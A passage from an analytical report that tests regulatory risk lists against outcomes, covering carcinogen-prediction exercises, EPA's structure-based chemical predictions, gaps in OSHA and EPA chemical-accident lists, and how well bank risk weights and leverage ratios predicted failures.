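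The organisers chose 30 chemicals for the second round, which Bristol and colleagues described in 1996. The first results were no better. Of the 13 chemicals with provisional results by 1997, Progol predicted 7 correctly, the same number as the rule of calling every chemical carcinogenic. *An assessment of submissions made to the Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge* (Srinivasan, King and Bristol, 1999) later compared 18 methods on the 18 chemicals that all of them had covered. Only three of the nine methods based on expert knowledge did at least as well as that rule, compared with seven of the nine based on machine learning. But the machine-learning teams could enter after some of the results were known, and the organisers had to trust them not to use those results.

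Accuracy is a poor measure for a safety regulator, because it counts a missed carcinogen and a false alarm as equally bad. Srinivasan and his co-authors therefore also looked for methods that missed at most a quarter of the carcinogens and wrongly flagged at most half of the other chemicals. Six machine-learning methods met both limits, but only one expert-based method, OncoLogic, did.

### EPA's predictions and Europe's tests

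The European Community required companies to submit a "base set" of tests for any new chemical sold in quantities above one tonne a year. In the joint project, EPA experts checked their methods against these tests by making structure-based predictions for 144 of the chemicals. The predictions came after the tests, whereas in the cancer exercises they came first, but the comparison covered many more kinds of harm.

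EPA reported that its predictions of short-term health effects matched the tests 78% to 88% of the time. That sounds good until you look at the harmful chemicals separately. The scores below come from the counts that EPA gave for each effect:

| Effect | Coverage | Precision | Correct overall | *Call everything harmless* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous if swallowed | 14% (3 of 21) | 75% (3 of 4) | 87% | *85%* |
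| Skin irritation | 64% (14 of 22) | 44% (14 of 32) | 82% | *85%* |
| Eye irritation | 67% (26 of 39) | 59% (26 of 44) | 78% | *73%* |
| Skin allergy | 32% (9 of 28) | 69% (9 of 13) | 84% | *80%* |

Most of the chemicals were harmless in any given test, so the experts could be right most of the time while missing most of the dangerous ones. They rated 18 of the 21 poisonous chemicals as low concern. For skin irritation, they would have scored slightly higher by calling every chemical harmless, and at least six of their eight misses were chemicals that burn the skin. Still, in all four rows, a chemical that EPA flagged was at least four times as likely to be harmful as one it didn't flag.

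The comparison is a little unfair to EPA, which doesn't normally predict irritation or allergy and puts little weight on acute poisoning. It focuses more on the effects of long exposure. In the European test closest to this, animals received repeated doses for 28 days, and EPA's level of concern matched the result for only 57% of chemicals. In 27% of cases, EPA predicted low concern but the animal results were worse, usually by only one level.

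The experts did best on questions about the environment. They were right 93% of the time about whether a chemical would break down easily, although the two sides measured this differently. Their toxicity estimates came within a factor of ten of the test results in 82% of cases for fish and 71% for water fleas. By the same standard, they were right about 60% to 68% of the time on solubility, vapour pressure and how a chemical divides between oil and water. Some of these errors arose because companies tested chemicals as sold, with their impurities, while EPA predicted the behaviour of the pure substance.

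For mutations, EPA reported that its predictions agreed with the tests on 94% of the chemicals. The initial agreement was 85%, with disagreements on 21 of the 144 chemicals. EPA reached the higher figure by deciding that the test was probably wrong in 12 of those 21 cases, because laboratories had used a type of test known to miss mutations caused by that class of chemical. EPA may well have been right, and its European partners agreed that the tests had a problem with false negatives. But reclassifying test results after comparing them with the predictions will nearly always raise the reported agreement.

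The European Commission concluded that structure-based prediction might replace some tests on breakdown and aquatic toxicity, but not those on irritation or allergy. It also doubted that the method would transfer to Europe, where 12 national authorities all needed to reach the same answer, while EPA had a team of specialists who had worked together for years. One of the Commission's conditions for accepting predictions was that they could be used to put a chemical into a danger category but never to keep it out of one. The figures for poisoning and allergy support that rule, since most of EPA's few warnings were correct but the absence of a warning was weak evidence that a chemical was safe.

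### More recent results

Later work suggests that prediction is most reliable within a narrow family of chemicals. Nitrosamines, which form in some foods, nearly all start to cause cancer in the same way, by altering DNA. *Risk assessment of N‐nitrosamines in food* (2023) reports that the Ames test predicts very well which nitrosamines cause cancer in rodents, better than it does for other carcinogens that damage DNA. The test predicts their potency poorly, so a regulator could use it to decide which nitrosamines to list but not how to rank them.

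Carcinogens that don't damage DNA are still hard to predict. *Applicability of Scrape Loading-Dye Transfer Assay for Non-Genotoxic Carcinogen Testing* (2021) compared OncoLogic's ratings of 143 chemicals with a laboratory test of whether cells can still pass signals to their neighbours, which some of these carcinogens prevent. The two agreed on only half of the chemicals. OncoLogic rated several chemicals that IARC lists as known, probable or possible human carcinogens, including the pesticide dieldrin and the mould toxin ochratoxin A, as being of no more than low, marginal or equivocal concern. The cell test detects only one route to cancer, so the low agreement doesn't measure OncoLogic's error rate.

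Model builders now pay more attention to when a prediction can be trusted. Brown, Sangion and colleagues (2025) compared three software packages that estimate how a chemical divides between water, air and an oily solvent, one of the properties that EPA's experts had struggled with. They assessed each package's accuracy, its uncertainty estimates and its "applicability domain", the range of chemicals similar enough to its training data for it to handle. EPA's experts faced the same limit in 1993, when several of their wrong predictions about mutations were for chemicals with no tested analogue.

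### Rodents, people and chemicals nobody checks

You might not learn much about people even from a perfect forecast of a rodent test. Results in rats and mice often differ. Of the 18 carcinogens in Cox's data that laboratories had tested in both species, 7 caused cancer in only one. Diesel exhaust doesn't seem to cause lung cancer in species other than rats.

*Are animal models predictive for humans?* (2009) accepts that every well-studied human carcinogen also causes cancer in at least one animal species. But this shows only that animal tests can detect known human carcinogens, and positive results in animals are easy to find. By 2004 the EPA had evaluated 160 chemicals using animal tests alone, and for 93 of them it could not determine whether they cause cancer in people.

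Precision also depends on what share of the chemicals are carcinogens. About half of those in the cancer exercises were, but the share among all new chemicals could be far lower. If it were 10%, and Tennant and Ashby's group caught carcinogens and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, the group would flag 430 of every 1,000 chemicals, and only 87 of those would be carcinogens. Its precision would fall from 71% to 20%.

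A prediction of harm can also be checked only if someone tests for that harm. EPA's experts suspected that 66 of the chemicals in the joint project had effects the European base set of tests didn't cover, mostly cancer or harm to unborn children. Nobody could tell whether they were right, and the Commission called the gap a considerable source of disquiet. Other chemicals have no prediction to check because Congress exempted those already on the market, including some PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds, from the new-chemical review it created in 1976.

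## Chemical accidents: substances on and off the regulators' lists

Whether a chemical causes an accident at a plant depends partly on what workers mix it with and how hot it gets. Two US agencies nevertheless each rely mainly on a list of chemicals to decide which plants must manage accident risk. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, compared both lists with two decades of accidents.

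### How a plant comes under the rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The standard applies to any process that contains at least a threshold quantity of one of 137 listed chemicals, six of which appear twice under different names. It also applies to flammable liquids and gases as a class, when 10,000 pounds or more are kept in one place. A plant with a covered process must run a 14-part safety programme, which includes analysing what could go wrong in each such process.

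OSHA identified chemicals that could react violently by using ratings that the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a standards body, had published in 1975. The ratings ran from 0, for a chemical that is stable even in a fire, to 4, for one that can explode at normal temperature and pressure. OSHA listed 38 chemicals with a rating of 3 or 4.

EPA's Risk Management Program followed in 1996 and also protects people who live near a plant. It applies to processes with more than a threshold quantity of any substance on EPA's list, which had 130 entries, all listed because they were toxic or flammable. Congress had also told EPA to consider reactivity, but EPA decided that it had too little technical information to write criteria for it and listed no substances for being reactive.

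Both agencies also have a residual clause, a rule that covers unlisted chemicals if they meet a general test of danger. OSHA can fine an employer over an unlisted chemical if it shows, among other things, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard. An industry standard would be good evidence of that, but CSB found none for managing reactive hazards. EPA had used its clause to issue an order over a reactive hazard only once.

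### The 167 incidents

CSB's *Incident Data* (2003) covers 167 US incidents from January 1980 to June 2001 in which a chemical reaction got out of control and caused injury, death, significant property damage, contamination or an emergency for the neighbours. More than half involved chemicals that the rules did not cover. Forty-eight of the incidents were fatal, and they killed 108 people. CSB staff spent nearly six months searching more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical literature and news reports. They left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives factories, military sites and ordinary fires.

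| | Chemical covered | Chemical not covered | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA standard | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA rule | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Coverage was therefore between 30% and 50% for OSHA and between 20% and 40% for EPA, depending on the unknown cases. The true figures could be lower, because CSB couldn't tell whether each plant had enough of a covered chemical to exceed the threshold. OSHA's choice of reactive chemicals seems to have added little to its coverage. Only about 10% of the incidents involved chemicals with an NFPA rating of 3 or 4, so most of the covered incidents probably involved chemicals that OSHA regulated as toxic or flammable.

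The 167 accidents all involved reactions that got out of control, so these figures don't measure how well the lists predict chemical accidents in general. They exclude, for example, a toxic gas leak from a corroded pipe, which is the kind of accident EPA's list was meant to cover. The low coverage does show what happened when EPA left out a hazard that Congress had asked it to consider.

Accidents that the rules prevented can't explain much of EPA's low coverage, because plants had until June 1999 to submit their first plans and the study period ended two years later. They could explain more of OSHA's, because its standard dates from 1992. Incidents from before 1992 would test OSHA's list without this problem, but CSB combined them with the later ones. The incident table it released in 2003 has a date and an OSHA entry for each incident, so other researchers could separate the two periods.

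The bigger obstacle is that the incident data don't show what share of all US chemical processes used covered chemicals. If the share was 5%, OSHA's coverage of 30% to 50% of incidents would mean that those processes had reactive accidents at 8 to 19 times the rate of the others, and OSHA would have chosen well. If the share was 40%, the relative rate would be between 0.6 and 1.5, and the list would be little better than a random one. CSB warned that its data could not support conclusions about accident rates or trends, and that its count of 167 incidents was almost certainly too low because the search missed many of the less severe ones.

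The percentages also give every incident the same weight. The 12 worst incidents caused 67 of the 108 deaths, so the share of deaths that involved covered chemicals could be very different from the share of incidents.

### Why the lists missed so many reactions

NFPA drew up its ratings for firefighters, who need to know whether a chemical in a burning building might explode. A rating describes how unstable a pure substance is under normal storage conditions, not how it behaves at higher temperatures or pressures, or in contact with anything other than water. NFPA told CSB that the ratings were not enough to decide which reactive chemicals to regulate.

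A rating of this kind works best for chemicals that explode when heated or struck, and these caused only 10% of the incidents. In 36%, incompatible chemicals came into contact. Another 35% were runaway reactions, in which the chemicals give off heat faster than the equipment can remove it, so the mixture gets hotter and the reaction speeds up. Whether this happens depends on the quantity, the cooling, the concentration and any impurities, as well as on the chemicals themselves. CSB couldn't determine the type of hazard in the remaining 19%.

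A fatal accident at the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan in 1999 involved two chemicals that were not on OSHA's list and had no NFPA rating. A supervisor mistook a delivery of sodium hydrosulfide for another chemical and told the truck driver to unload it into a tank of ferrous sulfate. The two produced hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver.

A longer list of single substances would have helped only partly. After an explosion killed five workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey in 1995, six unions petitioned OSHA to revise the standard, and later asked it to add every chemical rated 1 or 2. Together with the remaining 3s and 4s, these additions would have covered about 42% of the incidents in CSB's data, because the other chemicals were rated 0 or had no rating. A list of dangerous combinations would soon become unmanageable, since a thousand chemicals make 499,500 pairs, even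 without accounting for temperature or concentration.

Yet most of these accidents were foreseeable, since more than 90% involved hazards already described in published literature. CSB had some information about causes for 37 incidents, and only one of them involved a previously unknown hazard. Chemists knew about the dangerous reactions, but a list of substances was a poor way to get that knowledge to the plants that needed it.

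### Concept Sciences, West Fertilizer and Optima Belle

In February 1999, Concept Sciences was making its first full-scale batch of 50% hydroxylamine solution near Allentown, Pennsylvania. During distillation, the concentration in one tank reached 86%, and hydroxylamine can explode at about 85%. The resulting explosion killed four employees and a worker at a neighbouring business. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list but not on EPA's. OSHA's list correctly predicted the danger, but the listing didn't prevent the explosion. CSB found that the company had not adequately evaluated the hazard while developing the process.

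The explosion at West Fertilizer in Texas in April 2013 killed 15 people and injured more than 260, according to CSB (2026). It also damaged more than 350 homes and three schools. The chemical was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that was on neither OSHA's nor EPA's list. In comments to OSHA after the accident, CSB noted that ammonium nitrate had one of NFPA's two highest ratings. OSHA had picked its reactive chemicals from the group with those ratings but had left ammonium nitrate out. An ordinary list could have included it, since the danger could be identified without a theory of mixtures. CSB has asked EPA to add the chemical to its list.

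Optima Belle, a contract manufacturer in West Virginia, was drying a chlorine-based sanitising compound for another company in December 2020 when the compound began to decompose. The dryer exploded and released chlorine. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) reports that one worker died, debris landed almost half a mile away, and people within two miles had to stay indoors for more than four hours. According to *CSB Recommendations on Reactive Hazards to EPA and OSHA*, by the consultancy Primatech, neither agency's rule covered the process and Optima had no process safety programme. CSB concluded that the gap in the rules contributed to the accident, which is plausible because coverage would have required a hazard analysis. But OSHA's list already included hydroxylamine when the Concept Sciences plant exploded, so coverage might not have been enough to prevent the accident at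 Optima.

### Evaluating processes instead of listing substances

CSB concluded in 2002 that lists of chemicals were inadequate for regulating reactive hazards. It asked OSHA to extend the standard to dangerous combinations and process conditions, and to require companies to look specifically for reactive hazards when they analyse a process. Companies would have to consult several sources, such as reference books, test data and reports of earlier accidents. They would also consider how much heat and gas a reaction could release and how fast, the temperature at which the materials start to break down, and what a contaminant could do.

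CSB left the exact test for coverage to OSHA but described several options. OSHA could cover any substance or mixture whose reaction releases more than a set amount of heat, such as 100 calories per gram. Or it could base coverage on the hazard evaluation, an approach regulators could also consider for AI. If a company's experts found that a process could cause a catastrophe, the full rules would apply. Companies could earn exemptions by showing that blast walls or other safeguards would contain the worst plausible accident.

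Regulators would still have to classify companies to decide which ones must do an evaluation. CSB suggested using a company's industry, accident history or number of employees. About 70% of the 167 incidents happened in chemical manufacturing, so a rule for that whole industry would have covered more incidents than either list, but it would also have included many plants that would never have had a serious accident. It would still have missed the other 30%, which happened at places such as warehouses, refineries and waste processors.

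Companies also have to evaluate hazards well. More than 60% of the incidents with any information about causes involved poor identification or evaluation of hazards. That supports CSB's proposal, but it also shows how easily a company can get the evaluation wrong. CSB accepted that both companies and regulators would need experts to make the system work.

Industry objected mostly to the cost. In 1996 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute opposed the unions' petition, telling OSHA that a wider standard would greatly increase costs, many of them for small businesses, without substantial benefits. They had considered several ways to regulate reactive chemicals and found technical difficulties with each. Industry was more receptive to CSB's approach. EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards* (2002) quotes a spokesman for the American Chemistry Council, the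 renamed Chemical Manufacturers Association, who welcomed "performance-based" rules in place of a specific list and promised new guidelines for the industry.

The agencies had other objections. OSHA had dropped its plans for a reactive-hazards rule in 2001, citing limited resources and other priorities. EPA said it had not found a technically sound way to identify reactive substances. It also read the law as requiring each substance to be named, which would rule out regulating a whole class. CSB advised EPA to ask Congress for more authority if necessary.

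New Jersey's rules list both individual reactive chemicals and "functional groups", parts of a molecule that may make a chemical reactive when mixed with another. These groups resemble the structural alerts that toxicologists use, and listing them lets the state cover mixtures without naming each one. The US Chemical Safety Board urged OSHA to consider the same approach.

OSHA has so far acted only on a smaller request from CSB, to record reactive incidents as a way to measure progress. OSHA refused in 2003 but has collected such data since 2014, and CSB closed the request as fulfilled in 2021, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*. In July 2023, after investigating Optima Belle, CSB sent OSHA an updated version of its main request, almost 21 years after the original.

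### The 2026 proposal and the accident record

EPA said in 2022 that it intended to review its list with reactive hazards in mind and to treat ammonium nitrate as a priority. *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, which EPA proposed in February 2026, would reduce the duties of plants already covered. It would remove or weaken many of the requirements added in 2024, including those on safer technology, independent audits and workers' power to stop dangerous work. EPA expects this to save about $235 million to $242 million a year. The proposal would add no substances to the list and would leave the general duty clause unchanged.

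CSB replied in May that the proposal would be "a significant step backwards". It repeated its two open requests, to cover reactive hazards and to cover ammonium nitrate. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026, when the law firm Spencer Fane described it in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*.

EPA justifies the cuts partly by citing a lack of specific data showing that the current standards reduce accidents. CSB objects that EPA would remove the 2024 requirements before plants had fully implemented them, so nobody could ever measure their effect.

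Accidents at covered plants seem to have fallen. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA cited a decline from 2014 to 2023 as a sign that existing prevention programmes were sufficient. The network, a group of former EPA staff, replied that these figures predate the main requirements of the 2024 rule. It added that covered plants still had 335 reportable accidents with effects beyond the site in those ten years, about 34 a year.

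A decline under the older rules may have other causes, such as plant closures or safety improvements across the whole industry. It also doesn't show that stricter rules would achieve nothing more. A fairer test would compare plants just above a threshold quantity with similar plants just below it, before and after the rules took effect. This would require data from outside EPA's accident reports, because plants below the threshold don't have to file them.

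## Banks: official risk weights tested against failures

Bank regulators grade every type of asset a bank can own, from government bonds to consumer loans, by how risky they consider it, whereas EPA and OSHA either list a chemical or leave it off. Banks must hold more capital against the assets graded as riskier. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Researchers can test these grades more thoroughly than the chemical lists because US banks report their accounts every quarter, whether or not they later fail.

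### From asset to capital requirement

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, issued its first rules in 1988. Under these rules, known as Basel I, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight, added up the results and held capital worth at least 8% of the total. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, give examples of the weights: 0% for cash, 20% for claims on banks in OECD countries, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for personal consumer loans. For any one type of asset,

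capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount held.

A bank with $100 of mortgages at a 50% weight therefore needs $4 of capital. If it holds the same loans as top-rated securities with a 20% weight, it needs only $1.60, and a government bond with a 0% weight requires no capital. With $4 of capital, the bank could own $100 of mortgages, $250 of the securities or any amount of government bonds, so a weight that is too low lets a bank grow very large on very little capital.

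In 2004 the Committee agreed on Basel II, which based many weights on credit ratings and let some banks calculate weights with their own statistical models. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimated that a large bank's capital calculation had grown from fewer than ten steps to several million.

Researchers test the weights by comparing how well two ratios predict bank failures. The risk-weighted ratio is capital divided by weighted assets. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, as if every asset had a weight of 100%. (Despite the name, a higher leverage ratio means that the bank has borrowed less.) If two banks each have $50 of capital and $1,000 of assets, both have a leverage ratio of 5%. But if one holds only consumer loans and the other only mortgages, their risk-weighted ratios are 5% and 10%. If the weights reflect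 risk accurately, the consumer lender should be more likely to fail, and the risk-weighted ratio should predict failures better.

### Failures among ordinary US banks

Risk weights made almost no difference to predictions of bank failure one year ahead. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) ranked US commercial banks by leverage ratio and by risk-weighted capital ratio, then checked which banks failed between 1989 and 1993. The 5% of banks with the lowest leverage ratios accounted for 577 of the 628 failures in the following year, and the 5% with the lowest risk-weighted ratios accounted for 576.

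Either group would score far better as a risk list than the FDA's high-risk device class. Coverage was 92% and precision was 26%, and the listed banks failed at more than 200 times the rate of the others. But the lists mostly identified banks already in trouble. More than a third of the banks that failed within a year had already lost all their capital. Under a 1991 law, supervisors must also shut a bank whose capital falls below about 2% of its assets, so a low leverage ratio can cause the failure it predicts.

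The weights helped slightly over longer periods. In *When Gauging Bank Capital Adequacy, Simplicity Beats Complexity*, Seamans (2013) ran a similar test at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas on 410 banks that failed or needed government assistance between 2008 and 2012.

| Failures | Coverage, leverage ratio | Coverage, risk-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–93, in the first year | 92% | 92% |
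| 1989–93, in the second year | 66% | 71% |
| 2008–12, within one year | 77% | 79% |
| 2008–12, within two years | 51% | 57% |

Estrella and colleagues flagged the lowest 5% of all banks, while Seamans set the cut-off to flag 5% of the banks that didn't fail.

Estrella and colleagues also took each bank's capital at the start of 1988 and looked at which banks failed by the end of 1993. The risk-weighted ratio again did better, though neither ratio explained much of the pattern. Their explanation is that even a very risky loan seldom defaults within months, so differences between assets take years to appear. The 1988 comparison is probably the fairest test of the original weights, because banks had had little reason by then to rearrange their assets to suit them. US banks didn't report risk-weighted ratios until after 1990, so the researchers calculated the early ones from the banks' accounts.

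Regulators act on fixed minimum ratios rather than rankings, and few failing banks fell below these minimums until shortly before failure. Seamans found that only 21% of the banks that failed within two years had a leverage ratio below the 4% minimum, and only 14% had a risk-weighted ratio below its minimum, which was also 4%. The typical failing bank dropped below each minimum just one quarter before it failed. Precision was much better, since 59% of the banks below the minimum leverage ratio eventually failed.

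Mayes and Stremmel (2014), in *The Effectiveness of Capital Adequacy Measures in Predicting Bank Distress*, used a longer record, with 16,188 US banks and 553 failures or rescues from 1992 to 2012. They combined the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, in separate models, with measures such as bad loans and earnings. The detection rates were almost equal, at 80.11% of failures with the leverage ratio and 79.93% with the risk-weighted ratio, a difference of one bank. Mayes and Stremmel nevertheless concluded that the leverage ratio explained failures best.

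The result also depends on what counts as capital. Tier 1 capital is mostly shares and retained profits, while total capital adds weaker forms such as some long-term debt. Estrella and colleagues looked at banks just above US regulators' thresholds for a "well capitalized" bank. Within a year, 5.2% of banks just above the threshold for risk-weighted Tier 1 capital failed, compared with 1.4% for the leverage ratio and 0.4% for risk-weighted total capital. The last figure supports risk weights, although a stricter threshold will leave fewer failures above it whether or not the weights are accurate. In the later crisis, Mariathasan and Merrouche found that narrow measures such as Tier 1 predicted trouble better than broad ones.

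### The largest banks

The leverage ratio's advantage over the risk-weighted ratio is clearest among large banks. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks around the world with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, those 37 had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the others, a statistically significant difference. Their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. When they repeated the comparison on 8,500 mostly small US banks, 442 of which failed, only the risk-weighted ratio was significant.

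Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, found the same split within the United States. Yang tried to predict 417 bank failures from 2008 to 2012 using data from a year before each one, controlling for the bank's loans, earnings and funding, the local economy and the finances of any parent company. Across all banks, the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure equally well. Among the largest tenth, adding the leverage ratio improved a model that already had the risk-weighted ratio, but adding the risk-weighted ratio didn't improve one that already had the leverage ratio. Among smaller banks, the reverse was true. The result for large banks rests on only about 50 failures, hardly any of them among the 100 largest US banks. The government rescued many of those 100, and Yang didn't count rescues as failures.

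Studies of stock prices can include banks that survived with help. Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, compared capital with stock returns in several countries. Differences in capital hardly mattered to returns before the crisis, but during it banks with more capital had higher returns, especially among large banks. The 2010 version of the study reports that returns were more strongly linked to the leverage ratio than to the risk-weighted capital ratio. Returns are only a rough guide to how close a bank came to failing, because investors also respond to the prospect of a rescue.

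Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 589 banks in 16 countries. Between 2007 and 2010, governments recapitalised, nationalised or merged 178 of them, or let them go bankrupt. At the end of 2005, banks with riskier assets according to the official weights were more likely to end up in this group, while the leverage ratio did not predict which banks would. By the end of 2006, the leverage ratio was the better predictor and the weights had lost most of their predictive value. They conclude that risk weights predict bank distress in calm times but not when a crisis is near. But predictions from the 2005 data also covered a longer period, so this may be the same effect of forecast length that Estrella and colleagues found.

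Most of the 178 cases were recapitalisations, and these account for much of the change. At the end of 2006, the weights still helped to predict which banks governments would nationalise, merge or let go bankrupt, but not which they would recapitalise. Mariathasan and Merrouche suspect that officials distrusted the weights and relied on leverage when choosing which banks to recapitalise. If so, the leverage ratio was partly predicting the officials' decisions, and its advantage over the weights would be smaller in a count of outright failures.

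### Wrong weights, changed assets and manipulated models

A risk-weighted ratio could predict failure badly because regulators set the wrong weights, because banks moved into assets with low weights, or because banks used their own models to understate the risk of assets they already had. These explanations have different implications for other risk lists, but they are hard to tell apart because each leaves a bank with a healthy risk-weighted ratio and a low leverage ratio. For example, Mayes and Stremmel note that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its risk-weighted requirement shortly before it failed, although its leverage ratio was too low for today's rules.

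There is good evidence that the weights were too crude. They mainly measured the risk that borrowers wouldn't repay, but a bond with a weight of zero can still lose value when interest rates rise. Such losses contributed to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The weights also treated very different loans alike. Basel I gave most commercial real estate loans, a category that includes loans for construction and land development, the same 100% weight as an ordinary business loan. In Yang's data, the average bank that failed had 46% of its assets in commercial real estate loans.

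Internal models are unlikely to explain why the weights did badly for large banks in this sample, although Yang suggests they may. According to Mariathasan and Merrouche, US regulators didn't allow such models until after 2008, and then required them only for banks with at least $250 billion in assets or large foreign business. All 417 failed banks together had $236 billion in assets.

Banks have an incentive to move into low-weight assets, which makes them safer if the weights are right but draws them towards assets whose risk is underestimated if some weights are too low. In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), the economist José De Gregorio argues that this happened with mortgages. Banks borrowed to expand their mortgage lending, and because mortgages had a 50% weight, the banks' total assets grew much faster than their weighted assets. A weight that was roughly right when regulators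 chose it can also become too low as banks find the riskiest assets that qualify for it.

Detecting manipulation requires seeing the risk weights change while the assets stay the same. Mariathasan and Merrouche measured risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets. Among listed banks that later needed help or went bankrupt, this share fell by 10 to 15 percentage points from around 80%, mostly in 2004. Among the other banks it stayed near 60%. The troubled banks had also moved from mortgages towards government securities, but too little to explain the fall, so Mariathasan and Merrouche attribute most of it to changes in how the banks calculated risk.

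A comparison between countries supports this. In the US, Japan and South Korea, where banks couldn't yet use internal models, the weights remained informative in 2005 and 2006. They stopped being informative in countries that adopted Basel II early, mainly among banks with little capital or little competition. Those banks had more to gain from understating their risk, or had fewer rivals watching them.

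But most countries were not due to introduce Basel II until January 2007, so most banks could not yet have used its credit-risk models to set their requirements in 2004 or even 2006. Banks may have prepared early, but they could have done so by changing their assets as well as their models. The loan data might not show a change in assets, because they have no separate category for mortgage securities. A bank that swapped mortgages for top-rated securities, some of which later suffered heavy losses, would have reduced its risk-weighted assets without manipulating anything.

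A cleaner test is to have several banks assess the same assets. The UK's Financial Services Authority did this in 2009 with a hypothetical portfolio, and Mariathasan and Merrouche report that the banks' models produced a wide range of capital requirements. Asset shifting can't explain these differences, but honest disagreement can, so the exercise shows that the models were unreliable but not that anyone manipulated them. The case for crude weights and asset shifting as explanations is stronger, at least for the years before 2007.

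### Haldane's argument for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros argue that a complex rule can predict worse than a simple one even if nobody games it. The leverage ratio wrongly treats a government bond and a consumer loan as equally risky, but its weights aren't estimated, so they contain no estimation error. A large bank's models may need thousands of estimates for its loans and millions for its trading. A typical credit model uses 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one crisis cycle. With so little data on crises, estimation errors can outweigh the benefit of distinguishing safer assets from riskier ones. Haldane and Madouros expect complex rules to do better where risks are easier to measure, which would explain why risk weights worked for small US banks.

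They also fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to some US banks and used it to predict failures among the rest. De Gregorio notes that simple rules did better here too. Mayes and Stremmel had more success with a similar set of indicators. They fitted their model to data from 1992 to mid-2007, and it identified 83% of the failures that followed. But they used each bank's last available accounts, by which time many of the failing banks would already have been in obvious trouble.

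The comparison of large banks is weaker evidence for this argument than it looks. If Haldane and Madouros used ratios from the end of 2006, most of the banks were still applying Basel I to their loans. Regulators had allowed internal models since 1996, but only for trading risks. In that case, the comparison mainly tested the leverage ratio against a short table of fixed weights, so the leverage ratio's better performance is stronger evidence against those weights than against complex models.

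De Gregorio supports simple rules in general but suggests that the leverage ratio succeeded as a predictor because most regulators didn't limit it. Banks adjust their business to meet whatever requirement they face. Once every bank meets it, the regulated ratio no longer separates safe banks from dangerous ones, and some unregulated measure will predict failure better. If regulators had limited leverage instead, he argues, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor.

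The US record partly supports De Gregorio. US regulators had set minimum capital ratios since 1981, before risk weights existed, and in the long test that began in 1988, the new, unregulated risk-weighted ratio did better. Haldane and Madouros themselves suggest that the US leverage limit may have pushed banks into riskier assets, which the risk-weighted ratio would pick up. But De Gregorio's explanation can't account for Yang's results. Large and small US banks both faced limits on both ratios, yet the leverage ratio did better for large banks and the risk-weighted ratio for small ones.

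### Requiring both ratios

Basel III, agreed in 2010, kept the risk weights and added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, which also counts commitments that don't appear on a bank's balance sheet. Demirgüç-Kunt supported adding such a minimum because risk is hard to measure at large, complex institutions, but questioned keeping risk weights at the centre of the rules.

In the earlier example, $100 of any asset now needs at least $3 of capital. (This ignores slight differences in the kinds of capital the two rules count.) The mortgages still need $4, because the risk-weighted requirement is higher. The top-rated securities need $3 instead of $1.60, and the government bond needs $3 instead of nothing. The leverage ratio limits the damage when a weight is far too low, whether the regulator chose it badly or a bank manipulated it. It also gives banks less reason to understate their risk, since doing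 so can't reduce the requirement below $3.

The disadvantage is that the leverage ratio makes safe assets relatively expensive. Regulators apply both rules to the bank as a whole, and in this example the leverage ratio is stricter whenever a bank's average risk weight is below 37.5%. Without needing more capital, such a bank can replace government bonds with riskier assets until its average reaches that level. Estrella and colleagues warned in 2000 that a leverage requirement would encourage banks to sell low-risk assets such as US government bonds.

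## Investment products and systemic firms: ratings and designations against later losses

Many of Basel II's risk weights are based on credit ratings, which are letter grades from private agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), with triple-A for the safest debt. Regulators used the same grades in other rules. According to a summary of ratings research by the journal Review of Finance, regulation discourages insurance companies, and to a lesser extent pension funds, from holding low-rated bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, found that some investors had to use ratings.

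Credit ratings were an advance risk list that private firms wrote and governments enforced. Low-rated debt is on the list. Regulators expect almost no harm from triple-A debt, so a loss on a triple-A bond counts as a miss.

### Company bonds and mortgage securities

Credit ratings have predicted company defaults well. In 2024, 130 companies with an S&P rating at the start of the year defaulted, and 97 of them had started in the lowest category, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). A list of only the companies in that category would have had a coverage of 75%. S&P also calculates a Gini ratio, which would be 0% if ratings ranked companies no better than chance and 100% if the defaulters were always the lowest-rated companies. For US companies, the ratio was 86.2% in 2024, compared with a long-term average of 80.7%. S&P is evaluating its own ratings,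 but a default is hard to hide. As with the failing banks, some of this accuracy comes from companies that were already visibly in trouble.

Mortgage securities are harder to rate. A bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the payments in slices called tranches, and losses fall on the lowest tranche first. If a pool contains $100 million of loans and the triple-A tranche is $80 million, its holders lose nothing until losses exceed $20 million. If losses reach $25 million, they lose $5 million, or about 6%. The rating agency therefore has to predict how many borrowers will default together, which depends heavily on house prices. Before the crisis, agencies gave triple-A ratings to 80–95% of a typical deal backed by subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit) or slightly safer "Alt-A" loans.

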